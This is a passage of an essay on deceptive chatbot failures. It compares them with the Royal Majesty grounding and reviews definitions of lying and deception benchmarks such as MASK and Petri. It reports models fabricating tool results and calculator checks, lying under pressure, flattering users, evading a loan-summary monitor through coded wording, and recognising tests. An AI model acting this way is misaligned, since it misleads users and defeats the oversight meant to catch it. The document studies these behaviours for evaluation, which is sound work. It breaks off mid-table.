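A chat session and a fix cycle have a lot in common. In both, information changes form as it moves between media, nobody sees every step, and the finished answer doesn't show how it was produced. Whether someone catches a mistake depends on how the system is organised as well as on how good each part is.

The most obvious difference is that a bridge team has several people with overlapping skills who can check the work, while a chatbot user is often alone. But being alone can't be the whole problem, since a lone navigator can still take three bearings and see whether the lines meet. The student had only one answer from the chatbot and nothing to check it against.

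The team also repeats the same jobs every few minutes, so a strange number stands out. A chatbot user may ask about internships one minute and a rash the next, and the company may change the model or its tools overnight. Seifert and Hutchins point out that everyone within earshot can learn from a correction on the bridge, including people who will later have to catch the same error. But if the student types "that's wrong, the aquarium has three", nobody else learns anything unless the company reads the conversation or uses it for training.

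The most important difference for deceptive failures is that the model both does the work and reports on it. In navigation terms, it takes the bearing, writes it down, plots it and then describes how well the plotting went. On the ship, the plotter can check the bearings against each other without asking the pelorus operators. If the student asks the chatbot "are you sure?", the same model answers from the same empty list of search results. Asking it to search again with different words is much better, because a new search could find new evidence.

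### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

A ship's bridge can lose these advantages too. At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver lost the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, heading and speed. Nothing now corrected for the wind and current pushing the ship west.

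At 22:25 the next day, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. There were no injuries, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The crew had missed the change for some 33 and a half hours. (The NTSB says more than 34, which is roughly the time since leaving port.)

The receiver had signalled the change with one second of chirps, and it displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" from then on. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) retells the voyage from the crew's side and notes that the letters were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. Officers went there to read off a position, and the screen showed one. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that are available from data that people can observe as they work. By that standard, a tool log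 behind a link in a chat window is available, but hardly observable to someone with no reason to click.

The autopilot didn't detect the change either. The receiver marked its dead-reckoning positions as invalid, but the autopilot's makers hadn't programmed it to read that mark. They expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks or an unchanging position. The estimates arrived with the same label as real GPS positions, so the autopilot accepted them, much as the model accepted an empty list with a success code.

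Several checks remained, but most depended on the same faulty source. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would have sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position had differed from it by more than 200 metres. Both calculations used the same compass and speed data, so they agreed. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took it from the GPS receiver. A separate radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C, gave the correct position when the crew checked it after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since by then the ship was probably well over ten miles off its track.

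People also passed on conclusions as if they were observations. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and he told the captain that the ship had passed it. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy in the lanes but told the captain that he had. He later said he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy. The NTSB says that he deliberately misinformed the captain. Lützhöft and Dekker more charitably suggest that to him "passed the buoy" may have meant little more than "passed the place where the buoy should be". On either reading, he replaced a missing observation with an inference, as the model did when it told the student that there were no internships. Self-reporting can fail in people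 too, and the captain had no quick way to detect the failure.

Investigators reconstructed the failure from records, testimony and tests of the equipment; no ethnographer had been studying this bridge. A logging machine on the back wall of the bridge had recorded courses alternating between 197 and 000 degrees, while the ship was steering about 336. This evidence of the fault had been accumulating for almost the whole voyage, but apparently nobody was reading the log. A Coast Guard transcript of radio calls showed that the crews of two fishing boats had seen a large cruise ship far to the west of the shipping lanes.

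The accident supports the second premise only in its modest form. The receiver and the autopilot each worked as designed, so testing either one alone could easily have missed the problem. But the NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences through the system, would probably have revealed it. Engineers could have done this analysis without watching the crew, as long as they knew how the parts were connected.

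### A tool that also acts like a companion

The GPS receiver displayed only numbers. Osler thinks generative AI is unusual because it plays two roles at once. It is a cognitive artefact, a thing people use to remember, plan or reason, and it also comes across as a conversation partner, which Osler calls a "quasi-Other". Users can experience the chatbot this way without believing that it is a person.

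To illustrate the first role, Osler adapts a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook, which they argue is part of his memory. Osler gives Otto a chatbot that stores his earlier conversations. When Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, the list includes a museum that doesn't exist, and he goes looking for a place he now "remembers" liking. As with the false claim about Python, a tester could find this error in the reply without involving Otto.

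Osler thinks a tool can be more or less closely tied into someone's thinking, depending on things like how often they use it, how far they trust it and how personalised it is. A student with one question about internships is barely tied to the chatbot, while Otto depends on his every day. The first premise is therefore much stronger for some users than for others.

The second role matters most when the user brings the false belief, as Chail did with his Replika companion. In a milder example, Osler describes asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests steps such as hiring a lawyer. People often check their sense of reality against someone else's. Someone who hears a ringing noise might ask their partner about it, which helps because the partner can listen independently. A chatbot usually has only the user's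 account, so its agreement adds little evidence, just as the autopilot's agreement with the GPS receiver added none.

Osler's argument is philosophical and rests on a few cases, so it can't show how common such failures are. She also says it's speculative that the companion's approval helped turn Chail's delusion into action. She accepts that most of her worries about chatbots still hold if a reader rejects distributed cognition. Button thought much the same about the navigation study.

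### Does a wider unit of analysis excuse the model?

Attributing a failure to a system can look like excusing somebody. In *How a cockpit calculates its speeds*, Henriqson, van Winsen, Saurin and colleagues (2011) studied how airline crews work out take-off speeds, using flight observations, interviews and 22 events in which the calculation went wrong. They treat people and artefacts as equal contributors and locate the weak points in interactions, not in any one person or device. A chatbot company could use this language to argue that the false claim about Boston came from an interaction, and that the student should have searched again.

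But where a failure arises is a separate question from who can fix it. The NTSB traced the grounding to the officers, the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system, and it still made recommendations to each party that could act. It asked the receiver's maker to fit alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them, the autopilot's maker to have the autopilot compare positions from several independent receivers, and the cruise line to provide formal training. Lützhöft and Dekker thought the report still placed too much responsibility on the crew. The NTSB had criticised the officers for relying on the position alarm, and Lützhöft and Dekker asked why anyone would install a warning system that officers aren't supposed to rely on.

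The student's case divides similarly. The listings service could reject terms it doesn't recognise. *SilentProbe* compares service rules written only in prose with rules that software can check. Across three providers, 19 of 32 altered requests failed silently under the prose rules, and none of 87 did under the checkable ones.

The company that builds the chatbot can change its instructions. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, and dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. This might not have helped the student, since a model could reasonably mark an empty list as a success. But the change is very easy to make, and none of the nine agent frameworks they audited included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

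The model's developer also bears some responsibility. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 faced the same tasks and the same kinds of fault, but one fabricated more than three times as often as the other, so faulty tools alone can't explain the difference. Holding the tools fixed and changing the model shows how much the model contributes. Sethi and colleagues held the model fixed and changed what the tool returned, and the fabrication rate went from zero to 45.3%. A wider unit of analysis makes both comparisons possible. The student could have tried another search term, but had the least information of anyone involved and no power to change the service or the model.

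Fixes are harder to find when the user supplies the false belief. Osler suggests better safeguards, built-in fact-checking and less flattery, but doubts that they will be enough, because a chatbot can't easily check what users say about their own lives. According to Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*, she also argues that less flattery would reduce use and profits. She cites the backlash against the less flattering ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, after which OpenAI said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier".

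## What makes a chatbot's failure deceptive and what evidence shows it

An officer on the *Royal Majesty* reported a buoy he hadn't seen. Lützhöft and Dekker disagreed with the NTSB about whether he meant to misinform the captain, who formed the same false belief either way. No radar record could settle the dispute, because it is about what the officer was thinking.

People disagree about whether chatbots think at all. Some researchers define deception by what goes on inside the model, and others by what happens to the user. Anyone searching for deceptive failures has to choose a definition, because the two call for different evidence.

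### Lying, deceiving and misleading

A lie can be a true statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted view is that a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false and intends the other person to believe it. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He is lying because he thinks he is sending them to the wrong place, even though the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

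Some philosophers do not require an intention to deceive. Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". Under this definition, a servant lies if he tells an unwanted caller that the piano she hears is only the sound of him dusting the keys, whether or not he expects her to believe it.

On the traditional definition, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes is therefore not deception, though it is still a lie. People can also deceive without saying anything untrue. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She went on a date with him last night, but she replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true.

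The dictionary definition of "deceive", "to cause to believe what is false", doesn't require intention. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. By this definition, she has deceived him. Many philosophers find the definition too broad and would say she misled him rather than deceived him.

AI researchers divide along similar lines. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a "deliberate attempt" to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from research on animal behaviour, in which deception is a misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This definition leaves out intention, because researchers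 haven't agreed on whether models have any, and excludes hallucination (plain factual error). The category of deceptive failures is wider than either definition because it includes hallucinations that users would believe.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. In one task, a model plays a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, and another model plays the buyer. After each message from the seller, the researchers use a model to estimate what the buyer believes about the house. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the gap between those beliefs and the truth.

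In a simplified example, a house is small, but a buyer initially thinks there's a 50% chance that it's large. If the seller calls it spacious and the buyer's estimate rises to 90%, the gap between belief and truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9. If the seller admits that it's small and the estimate falls to 10%, the gap shrinks to 0.1. An older measure, deceptive regret, records only how far the belief moved, so it gives 0.4 in both cases. Belief misalignment matched human judgments of deception more closely than the existing measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tested. But their listener was a model that wasn't told to be suspicious, so the measure shows what a trusting reader would probably believe, not what any actual person believed.

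### When the user helps

The media scholar Simone Natale thinks this focus on the deceiver leaves out the user. In *Deceitful Media* (Natale, 2021), he introduces the term "banal deception" for deceptive mechanisms that are built into how a technology normally works. People take these mechanisms for granted and get some value from them. The mechanisms also leave gaps for the user to fill. For example, a voice assistant has no face or biography, so each user imagines a slightly different character. Users aren't simply fooled, since some wish Alexa goodnight while knowing that it doesn't sleep.

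Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, extends the idea from AI to digital media in general, with chatbots still among the examples. ChatGPT, for instance, displays its replies word by word, which encourages people to treat the software as a person even when every sentence in the reply is true.

Natale anticipates the objection that this stretches "deception" until it means ordinary perception. He answers that deception covers a spectrum, with fraud at one end, and that studying the subtle forms helps explain the obvious ones. That's reasonable for a media historian, but less helpful to someone compiling a list of failures. Cinema audiences see movement in still images, but they don't leave with a false belief about it. The concept is most useful where a habit misleads people. For example, people usually assume that someone who quotes an exact figure has looked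 it up, and they may assume the same of a chatbot that hasn't.

### Can a model believe or intend anything?

The argument that models have beliefs rests on how consistently they answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model a neutral question to find out what it "believes", then pressures it to say something else. If the model's neutral answers are consistent but it asserts the opposite under pressure, the benchmark counts that as a lie. A model that consistently names the wrong capital of Australia is inaccurate but honest. The test does not depend on whether the model believes things as people do.

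Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept neutral questioning as one of three grounds for ascribing a belief to a model. Another is clear evidence in the conversation, such as a tool result that states the fact. The third is training that the model could not have succeeded at without learning the fact. They call a falsehood "contextual" if the conversation alone is enough to establish what the model believed, and "introspective" if that requires investigating the model. When a model denies having a hidden goal, for instance, the transcript can't show whether the denial is honest.

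Hicks and colleagues, cited in *Don't believe anything I tell you, it's all lies!* (Holmquist and Nemeth, 2025), argue that language models cannot lie because lying requires an awareness of the truth, which they lack. On this view, chatbots produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth.

Indifference to the truth would rule out lying, but perhaps not every kind of deception. Some philosophers would say that a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but persuades a friend that it is, has deceived her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. The claim that a chatbot is indifferent to the truth is also partly about its behaviour, which researchers can test. A model that reliably answers correctly when asked neutrally but incorrectly under pressure doesn't look indifferent.

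Intention is harder to establish than belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares models with animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. A dog that whines to go out and then only plays in the garden could be doing something like bluffing, or it could have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether it stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical.

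Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model was planning to hide something or had picked up a reflex. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to make small changes to the situation and see how the output changes, which is difficult to do during a real conversation. Controlled tests are therefore better than fieldwork for establishing intent.

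In deployed products, a model that deceives while playing a character may just be following instructions. Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. If a chatbot's standing instructions wrongly state that it has run a program, its claim "I ran a program" is false and will mislead the user, but it may be no more of a lie than Steffi's remark about Lewis.

Somebody looking for failures in a product can leave most questions about the model's intent for later. A borrower who budgets for the wrong loan payment is just as badly off whether or not the model intended to deceive. Intent matters more for deciding what to do next. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure flattery from a model's behaviour and train it to flatter less, while a model that deceived strategically might behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

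### Five hard cases

When a chatbot supports a claim by citing a paper that doesn't exist, the citation is false and a student is likely to believe it. It is a lie only if the model would answer no when asked neutrally whether the paper exists. A librarian can find the false citation without knowing whether it is a lie.

**A claim to have used a tool.** Holmquist and Nemeth asked ChatGPT 4o mini, now an old model, to multiply 2,345 by itself. They chose it because it had no calculator. It answered 5,497,025, but the correct product is 5,499,025. When they said that their own calculation and two calculators all gave the correct figure, the model replied that it had recomputed the result "using a calculator or performing the multiplication manually" and suggested that the error might be in their input or display.

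Anyone with an answer key can see that the product is wrong. The claim about recomputing is harder to check. If the log has no calculator call, the model didn't use a calculator, but the claim also includes "manually" as an alternative, and it's not obvious what that would mean for a language model. The claim is still deceptive in its effect, since a reader would think an independent check had confirmed the number.

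**Concealed doubt.** Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves. In its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, the model notes that the timetable it found may be last year's. It then replies only "21:40". If the ferry does leave at 21:40, the reply is neither false nor a lie, and it would match any answer key. But a flat answer suggests confidence, so the traveller now believes that the chatbot was sure. Philosophers disagree about whether withholding a truth can count as deceiving, but here the omission also creates a false belief.

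A man shows a chatbot his short story, and he is pleased when it calls the story brilliant. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, counts sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as deception but calls it a more complex case than strategic deception. A tester can't look up whether the story is brilliant, but could give it to the same model as a stranger's work. A much harsher verdict would suggest that the praise depended on who was asking. The tester would have to word the request the same way in both versions, since asking for faults tends to produce them.

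The praise might still not deceive the writer, who may know that chatbots flatter and enjoy it anyway, as Natale would expect. To find out, someone has to ask him or see whether he acts on the praise, for example by sending the story to literary agents.

Users can misread a correct answer. For example, a chatbot correctly tells a woman that a screening test detects 90% of people who have a certain disease. She tests positive and concludes that there is a 90% chance she is ill. If 1 person in 100 has the disease and the test gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, then out of 1,000 people, about 9 ill people and 50 healthy people will test positive. Her real chance of being ill is therefore about 15%.

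The reply was true, and no plausible account of the model's beliefs would make it a lie. Whether it counts as a deceptive failure depends on whether most readers would draw the same conclusion she did. If they would, the reply was likely to mislead and should have included the 15%. If she alone drew that conclusion because she skimmed the reply on a crowded bus, it probably wasn't misleading.

### Sorting failures by the evidence

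Because the definitions overlap so much, it is more practical to sort failures by what an investigator has to compare the answer with:

| Type of evidence | Compare the answer with | What the comparison can show | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Known facts | False statements, including invented citations | Anyone with a reliable source |
| (b) | The tool log | False claims about what the system did | The company, or a researcher with access |
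| (c) | The reasoning trace, or a belief elicited separately | Lies, concealed doubt and praise that changes with the audience | The company for hidden traces; anyone who can query the same model for the rest |
| (d) | What the user came to believe or did | Misreadings, and whether a misleading answer worked | Someone who studies the user |
| (e) | Other sessions | Habits or false beliefs that build up, and faults too slight to notice once | Someone with records over time, or who follows users over time |

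One reply can need several of these. The loan example needs (a) for the payment, (b) for the claim about Python and (d) for the household budget. The division between (b) and (c) roughly follows Hollinsworth and colleagues. A tool result can establish what happened, but finding out what the chatbot believed requires further investigation. Smith and colleagues consider reasoning traces a sound basis for labelling deception in current models but doubt that they will remain a complete solution.

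Evidence across sessions comes in two forms. The first compares a chatbot's responses to many people. If it praises forty stories of very uneven quality, that shows a pattern that praise for one story would not, and researchers can see it without meeting the writers. The second follows one person over weeks, as in the companion chatbot case that Osler discusses.

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, suggest that a model's training and the user's own projection can "co-produce" deception. They want audits to follow interactions over time instead of examining static screenshots. Their main example is a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The parents contend that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and reinforced his emotional dependency. The proposal makes sense for harms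 that accumulate, but this is a position paper with no original data, and it conflates dependency with deception. People can depend heavily on a chatbot without believing anything false about it. To show deception, an auditor would have to identify the false belief as well as the growing reliance.

### What users recognise as deception

The obvious first step in gathering evidence of type (d) is to ask users. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US, then interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. They asked about false, inaccurate or misleading answers, and deliberately set aside whether a machine can intend to deceive. The survey took about four minutes and offered five preset categories, plus a space for other answers.

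Oversimplified answers were the most common complaint, reported by 118 people (54%). Outdated information was reported by 104, factual errors by 87, misleading implications by 59 and fabricated stories by 36, with many people choosing more than one. (The text gives 42% for outdated information, but 104 out of 220 is 47%.) Half of the respondents had run into such answers while doing research. Afterwards 54% kept using ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Only 9% said they always checked its answers. Half held the designers responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% users.

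Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive on purpose. One, an engineer, said "I take it as incompetence." Many had the most trouble with answers that were partly right. A marketing manager asked for current thought leaders in her industry and got a list that mixed real people with invented ones. A solicitor admitted that he would take the answer as the truth on unfamiliar subjects.

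These percentages don't show how common deceptive answers are, because Zhan and colleagues included only people who said they had already encountered one. The more serious problem is that people can report only deception they have recognized. If the marketing manager had never looked up the invented names, she would have had nothing to tell the interviewer. Natale likewise says that banal deception usually goes unnoticed by the people it deceives.

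The categories also include some ordinary disappointments. The interview examples include code that never ran and a newsletter that didn't match the user's style, and neither obviously left anyone with a false belief. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of self-reports, and they found that many participants couldn't explain how ChatGPT works despite rating their own knowledge as moderate or better. Narwane and colleagues cite the study as finding that language models exploit people's tendency to accept statements as true by default, but the study discusses that tendency only as background theory, and its survey didn't test it.

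The study is therefore decent evidence of what users notice and how they react, but it provides little evidence about deception that succeeds. Finding such deception requires comparing what users believe with the facts or the logs, which the users may never have seen.

### Two meanings of "appears only in interaction"

The argument for replacing benchmarks depends on the claim that some deceptive failures appear only when people really use a chatbot. This could mean that only real use *triggers* the failure. The false answer about internships in Boston is an example, since a benchmark designer might never have combined that question, that search term and that faulty service. But the evidence of the failure was in the log, so an engineer reading it a week later would have had a better view than a researcher sitting next to the student.

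It could also mean that the failure is visible only to someone who observes the user. For example, the transcript of the woman who misread her test result contains a correct answer and perhaps a thank-you. Her mistake exists only in what she believes and does next, so the chat records would not reveal it unless she happened to type it.

A failure may need a live service to occur or a study of the user to detect, without needing both. The misreading doesn't need a natural setting, because the same sentence would probably confuse people in a laboratory. The internship failure needed a live service, but it could be found without studying the student. Some cases need both, such as a false belief that grows over months of private conversation and shows up mainly in how the person treats their family.

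A researcher's presence has special value only for failures that are visible in the user. For failures that real use merely triggers, researchers mainly need the records, and someone who knows the trigger can often reproduce the failure. The fourth premise, that only observation of natural use reveals these failures, gets much of its appeal from treating the two kinds as one.

Even where someone has to study the user, that person needn't be an ethnographer. An interviewer could ask the woman how likely she thinks she is to be ill. An experimenter could show the chatbot's answer to 200 people and ask each of them the same question, which would show whether the wording tends to mislead or one reader misunderstood it. A field observer who saw only her couldn't tell. The observer is more likely to discover beliefs that nobody would think to ask about, such as the writer's assumption, as he addresses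 the thirtieth envelope, that the chatbot is hard on everyone else's stories even though it was kind about his.

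## What tests of a model on its own can measure

A benchmark can catch a model contradicting itself, but it can't show how a hopeful writer interprets a chatbot's praise. *The MASK Benchmark* questions models both neutrally and under pressure. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, built it from 1,500 situations that people wrote by hand. They published 1,000 of these and kept 500 private to help them notice if a developer has trained a model on the published ones.

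### How MASK detects a lie

Every example starts from a proposition, a simple statement with one detail left open. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, illustrates the method with the question of whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test goes roughly as follows (the ticket agent is invented):

1. The tester asks the model the question three separate times, with no pressure. If the answers differ, the test records that the model has no belief on the matter.
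2. For a yes-or-no question like this one, the tester also asks two related questions, such as whether woolly mammoths are extinct. The answers have to fit the earlier ones.
3. In a separate conversation, the tester applies pressure. The model's instructions might make it a ticket agent paid by the sale, and a father might write that his daughter will come only if she can see a live mammoth.
4. A second language model, called the judge, reduces each reply to "yes", "no" or no clear answer. "Some people say there are" counts as no clear answer.
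5. Ordinary code compares the results. A "yes" to the father after a steady "no" to the neutral question counts as a lie.

About 27% of the private examples have no neutral questions, because the model's instructions already contain the fact. For instance, a letting agent might tell its chatbot that a boiler failed inspection and urge it to reassure tenants. In these cases the test assumes that the model believes its instructions.

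The automatic judge can misread a reply. When the MASK team labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the judge's 86.4% of the time. The team also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question, meant to take the pressure off, to see whether it would admit to lying. Excluding evasive answers, its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This gives the labels some support, but GPT-4o's answers to the follow-up may also be unreliable, since the same labels show it lying in 44.5% of the examples.

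### Honesty scores and evasive answers

Among the ten models that the MASK paper lists, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The Scale Labs leaderboard uses the private examples and calculates each model's honesty score as 100 minus the percentage of lies. Scores range from about 42 to 96.28. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33 when it could reason before answering, GPT-4o scored 60.07, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.60. All three are old models by late 2026.

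The score is the percentage of responses that aren't lies, so it includes responses where the model dodges the question or has no stable belief. A model that answers honestly in 45 of 100 examples, dodges or has no stable belief in 30, and lies in 25 scores 75. A model that dodged every question would score 100. A score of 95 therefore means that 5% of responses were lies, not that 95% were honest. On the leaderboard, dodged questions and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If the top model falls in that range, it answered honestly under pressure only about 61% to 71% of the time.

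MASK deliberately tests only explicit falsehoods and leaves out deception by omission. Suppose a tenant asks the letting agent's chatbot whether the boiler passed its inspection, and it replies that the company takes maintenance very seriously. This reply would count in the model's favour, although the tenant may well conclude from it that the boiler passed. For many purposes, evading a question is still much better than lying.

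The MASK team also compared 27 models by the amount of computing used to train them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. That trend may be weakening. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's replication, describes full runs on seven newer models. Most of them fit the old trend, but two were far more honest than it predicted and were also at or near the top for accuracy.

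The original team thought high honesty scores probably come from developers' design choices and later training, and the two exceptions fit that explanation. Settings also affect the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.27 on the leaderboard without extended reasoning and 82.13 with it, so "the honesty of Claude 3.7 Sonnet" is underspecified in the same way as Trott's example about arithmetic.

### Petri and simulated users

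MASK tests a single reply under pressure, while other deception tests use more elaborate scenarios. Abdulhai et al. had a model sell a house to another model over several messages, and Sethi et al. and Kaynar et al. each gave models tools that failed. In each case, researchers had to build the scenario beforehand, which takes a lot of work and limits how many situations they can try.

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, automates most of that work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, released it as free software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester writes a seed, which is a short description of the situation to explore, in ordinary language. A model called the auditor uses the seed to invent a user, write the standing instructions and start a conversation with the model under test.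 A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other faults.

Besides sending messages, the auditor can invent tools, make up the results those tools return, and roll the conversation back to an earlier point, according to Anthropic. If the tested model gives a careful answer, the auditor can go back and send a different message, whereas Hutchins could not rerun the gyrocompass failure under different conditions.

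Simulated tools also make some lies easier to detect. If the auditor simulates a search tool that returns an empty list, and the tested model describes three search results, the transcript contains both the claim and the evidence against it. A user of a real chatbot usually can't compare its claims with a tool log.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, describes a library of more than 170 seeds, including one that tests for sycophancy towards a user who is having a manic episode. A company should know how its model would respond in a conversation like Jaswant Singh Chail's with his Replika companion before one happens, and a simulated user lets testers find out without involving anyone who is ill.

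Petri's first tests, on 14 leading models, uncovered deception among other problems, according to The Decoder. These tests don't give a failure rate, because an auditor that can rewind and try again will find more failures than ordinary users would. The simulated user is also one model's imitation of a person in that situation. A real person in a manic episode might send forty messages in a night, drop the subject for a week and then mention it in passing.

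### What a tester can control

In the tests with the ticket agent, the empty list and the manic user, the tester knows the truth because they chose or invented the facts. With a real user, an investigator often has to discover the truth first, and may never be able to if the conversation was about something private, such as someone's mother.

Control also lets researchers change one thing at a time. MASK added a short instruction before each pressure prompt, asking the model to answer honestly and truthfully. Honesty scores rose by 12.2 points for the small model Llama-2-7B and by 8.8 points for a larger model in the same family. The instruction must have caused most of that improvement, because nothing else had changed. Someone comparing two offices, one with the instruction and one without, would also have to consider differences in staff, questions and workloads.

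Giving every model the same prompts makes it easier to distinguish a real difference between models from luck. Suppose one model lies on 100 of 500 prompts and another lies on 125. If they had answered different sets of prompts, the margin of error on that five-point gap would be about five points, so the gap could be luck. If they answered the same prompts, the tester can look only at those on which one model lied and the other didn't. Perhaps the second model alone lied on 35 prompts and the first alone lied on 10. Two equally honest models would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

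The strongest practical reason to test a model on its own is that this can be done before release, when there is no public use to observe. A company deciding whether to release a model has to rely on such tests, on small trials with volunteers, or on replays of conversations that people had with an earlier model. Even after release, some situations are so dangerous that waiting to observe one in the field would be indefensible.

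### From a test score to real use

None of this measures how often a model deceives the people who use it. MASK tested its pressure prompts on seven models and looked for ones that worked. Scale Labs says that about 65% of the examples then passed a filter for criteria such as realism and factual clarity. That's a sensible way to build a hard test, but it makes the prompts very unlike typical chatbot use.

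Estimating how often a deployed chatbot lies in a tested situation requires both its benchmark score and how often that situation comes up. Suppose a model lies in 40% of high-pressure situations. It will tell 4 such lies per 100,000 turns if one turn in 10,000 involves that kind of pressure, and 400 if one turn in 100 does. A benchmark can measure the 40%, but the frequency of high-pressure turns has to come from records of real use.

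Even comparisons over time can mislead. OpenAI keeps sets of "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Its researchers checked 13 cases in which a type of forbidden content had become much more or less common in real use. Results on those prompts had correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 7 cases, about as many as guessing would. The cases didn't involve deception, so this is only indirect evidence about tests like MASK.

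Another doubt is whether a test measures the thing it is named after, a property researchers call construct validity. A spelling test in tiny print, for example, may partly measure eyesight. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Adam Mahdi, the senior author of a large trial of chatbots with the public, saying that many evaluations "fail to measure what they claim to measure".

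MASK handles part of this problem well because it separates lying from ignorance, which most tests of truthfulness mix together. But its examples involve different kinds of lies. In 12.4% of the private set, someone asks the model to produce disinformation, and in another 20.6%, someone asks it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A fake press statement written on request could deceive people who read it later, but it doesn't deceive the user who asked for it.

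Roughly a third of the examples therefore test whether a model will help a user deceive somebody else. That is worth knowing, but it's a different fault from falsely telling a borrower that a program has run. A company could improve its score a lot by training a model to refuse requests for disinformation, without reducing the model's false claims about tools. Separate results for each kind of example would be much more useful than the total to someone looking for failures that mislead users.

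The score may also reflect obedience, because many of the prompts assign the model a role with a motive to lie. MASK leaves out obvious fiction and silly requests to try to limit play-acting. The replication preview lists separating real deceptiveness from role-play and compliance as future work. Until someone does that, a developer whose model scores low can't tell whether to change how the model treats facts or how far it follows a company's instructions.

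### Tests that models can recognise

The MASK team also told its writers to avoid names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe" because such names could make a prompt look like a test. A model that recognises a test might behave differently than it does with real users. Researchers call a model's ability or tendency to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how recognisable various tests are. They took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and compared them to the same model's runs on a range of standard tests. Some were alignment tests, which look for behaviour the model's developers don't want, such as scheming or cheating on a task. Others measured skill at mathematics, programming and research questions. There were also deployment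 simulations, in which a model answers the openings of real conversations.

They used three measures. For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a whole conversation and classified it as ordinary use or a test. For the second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning trace for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. The third measured reasoning about how somebody is overseeing or scoring the model's work, which Williams and colleagues call metagaming.

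| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
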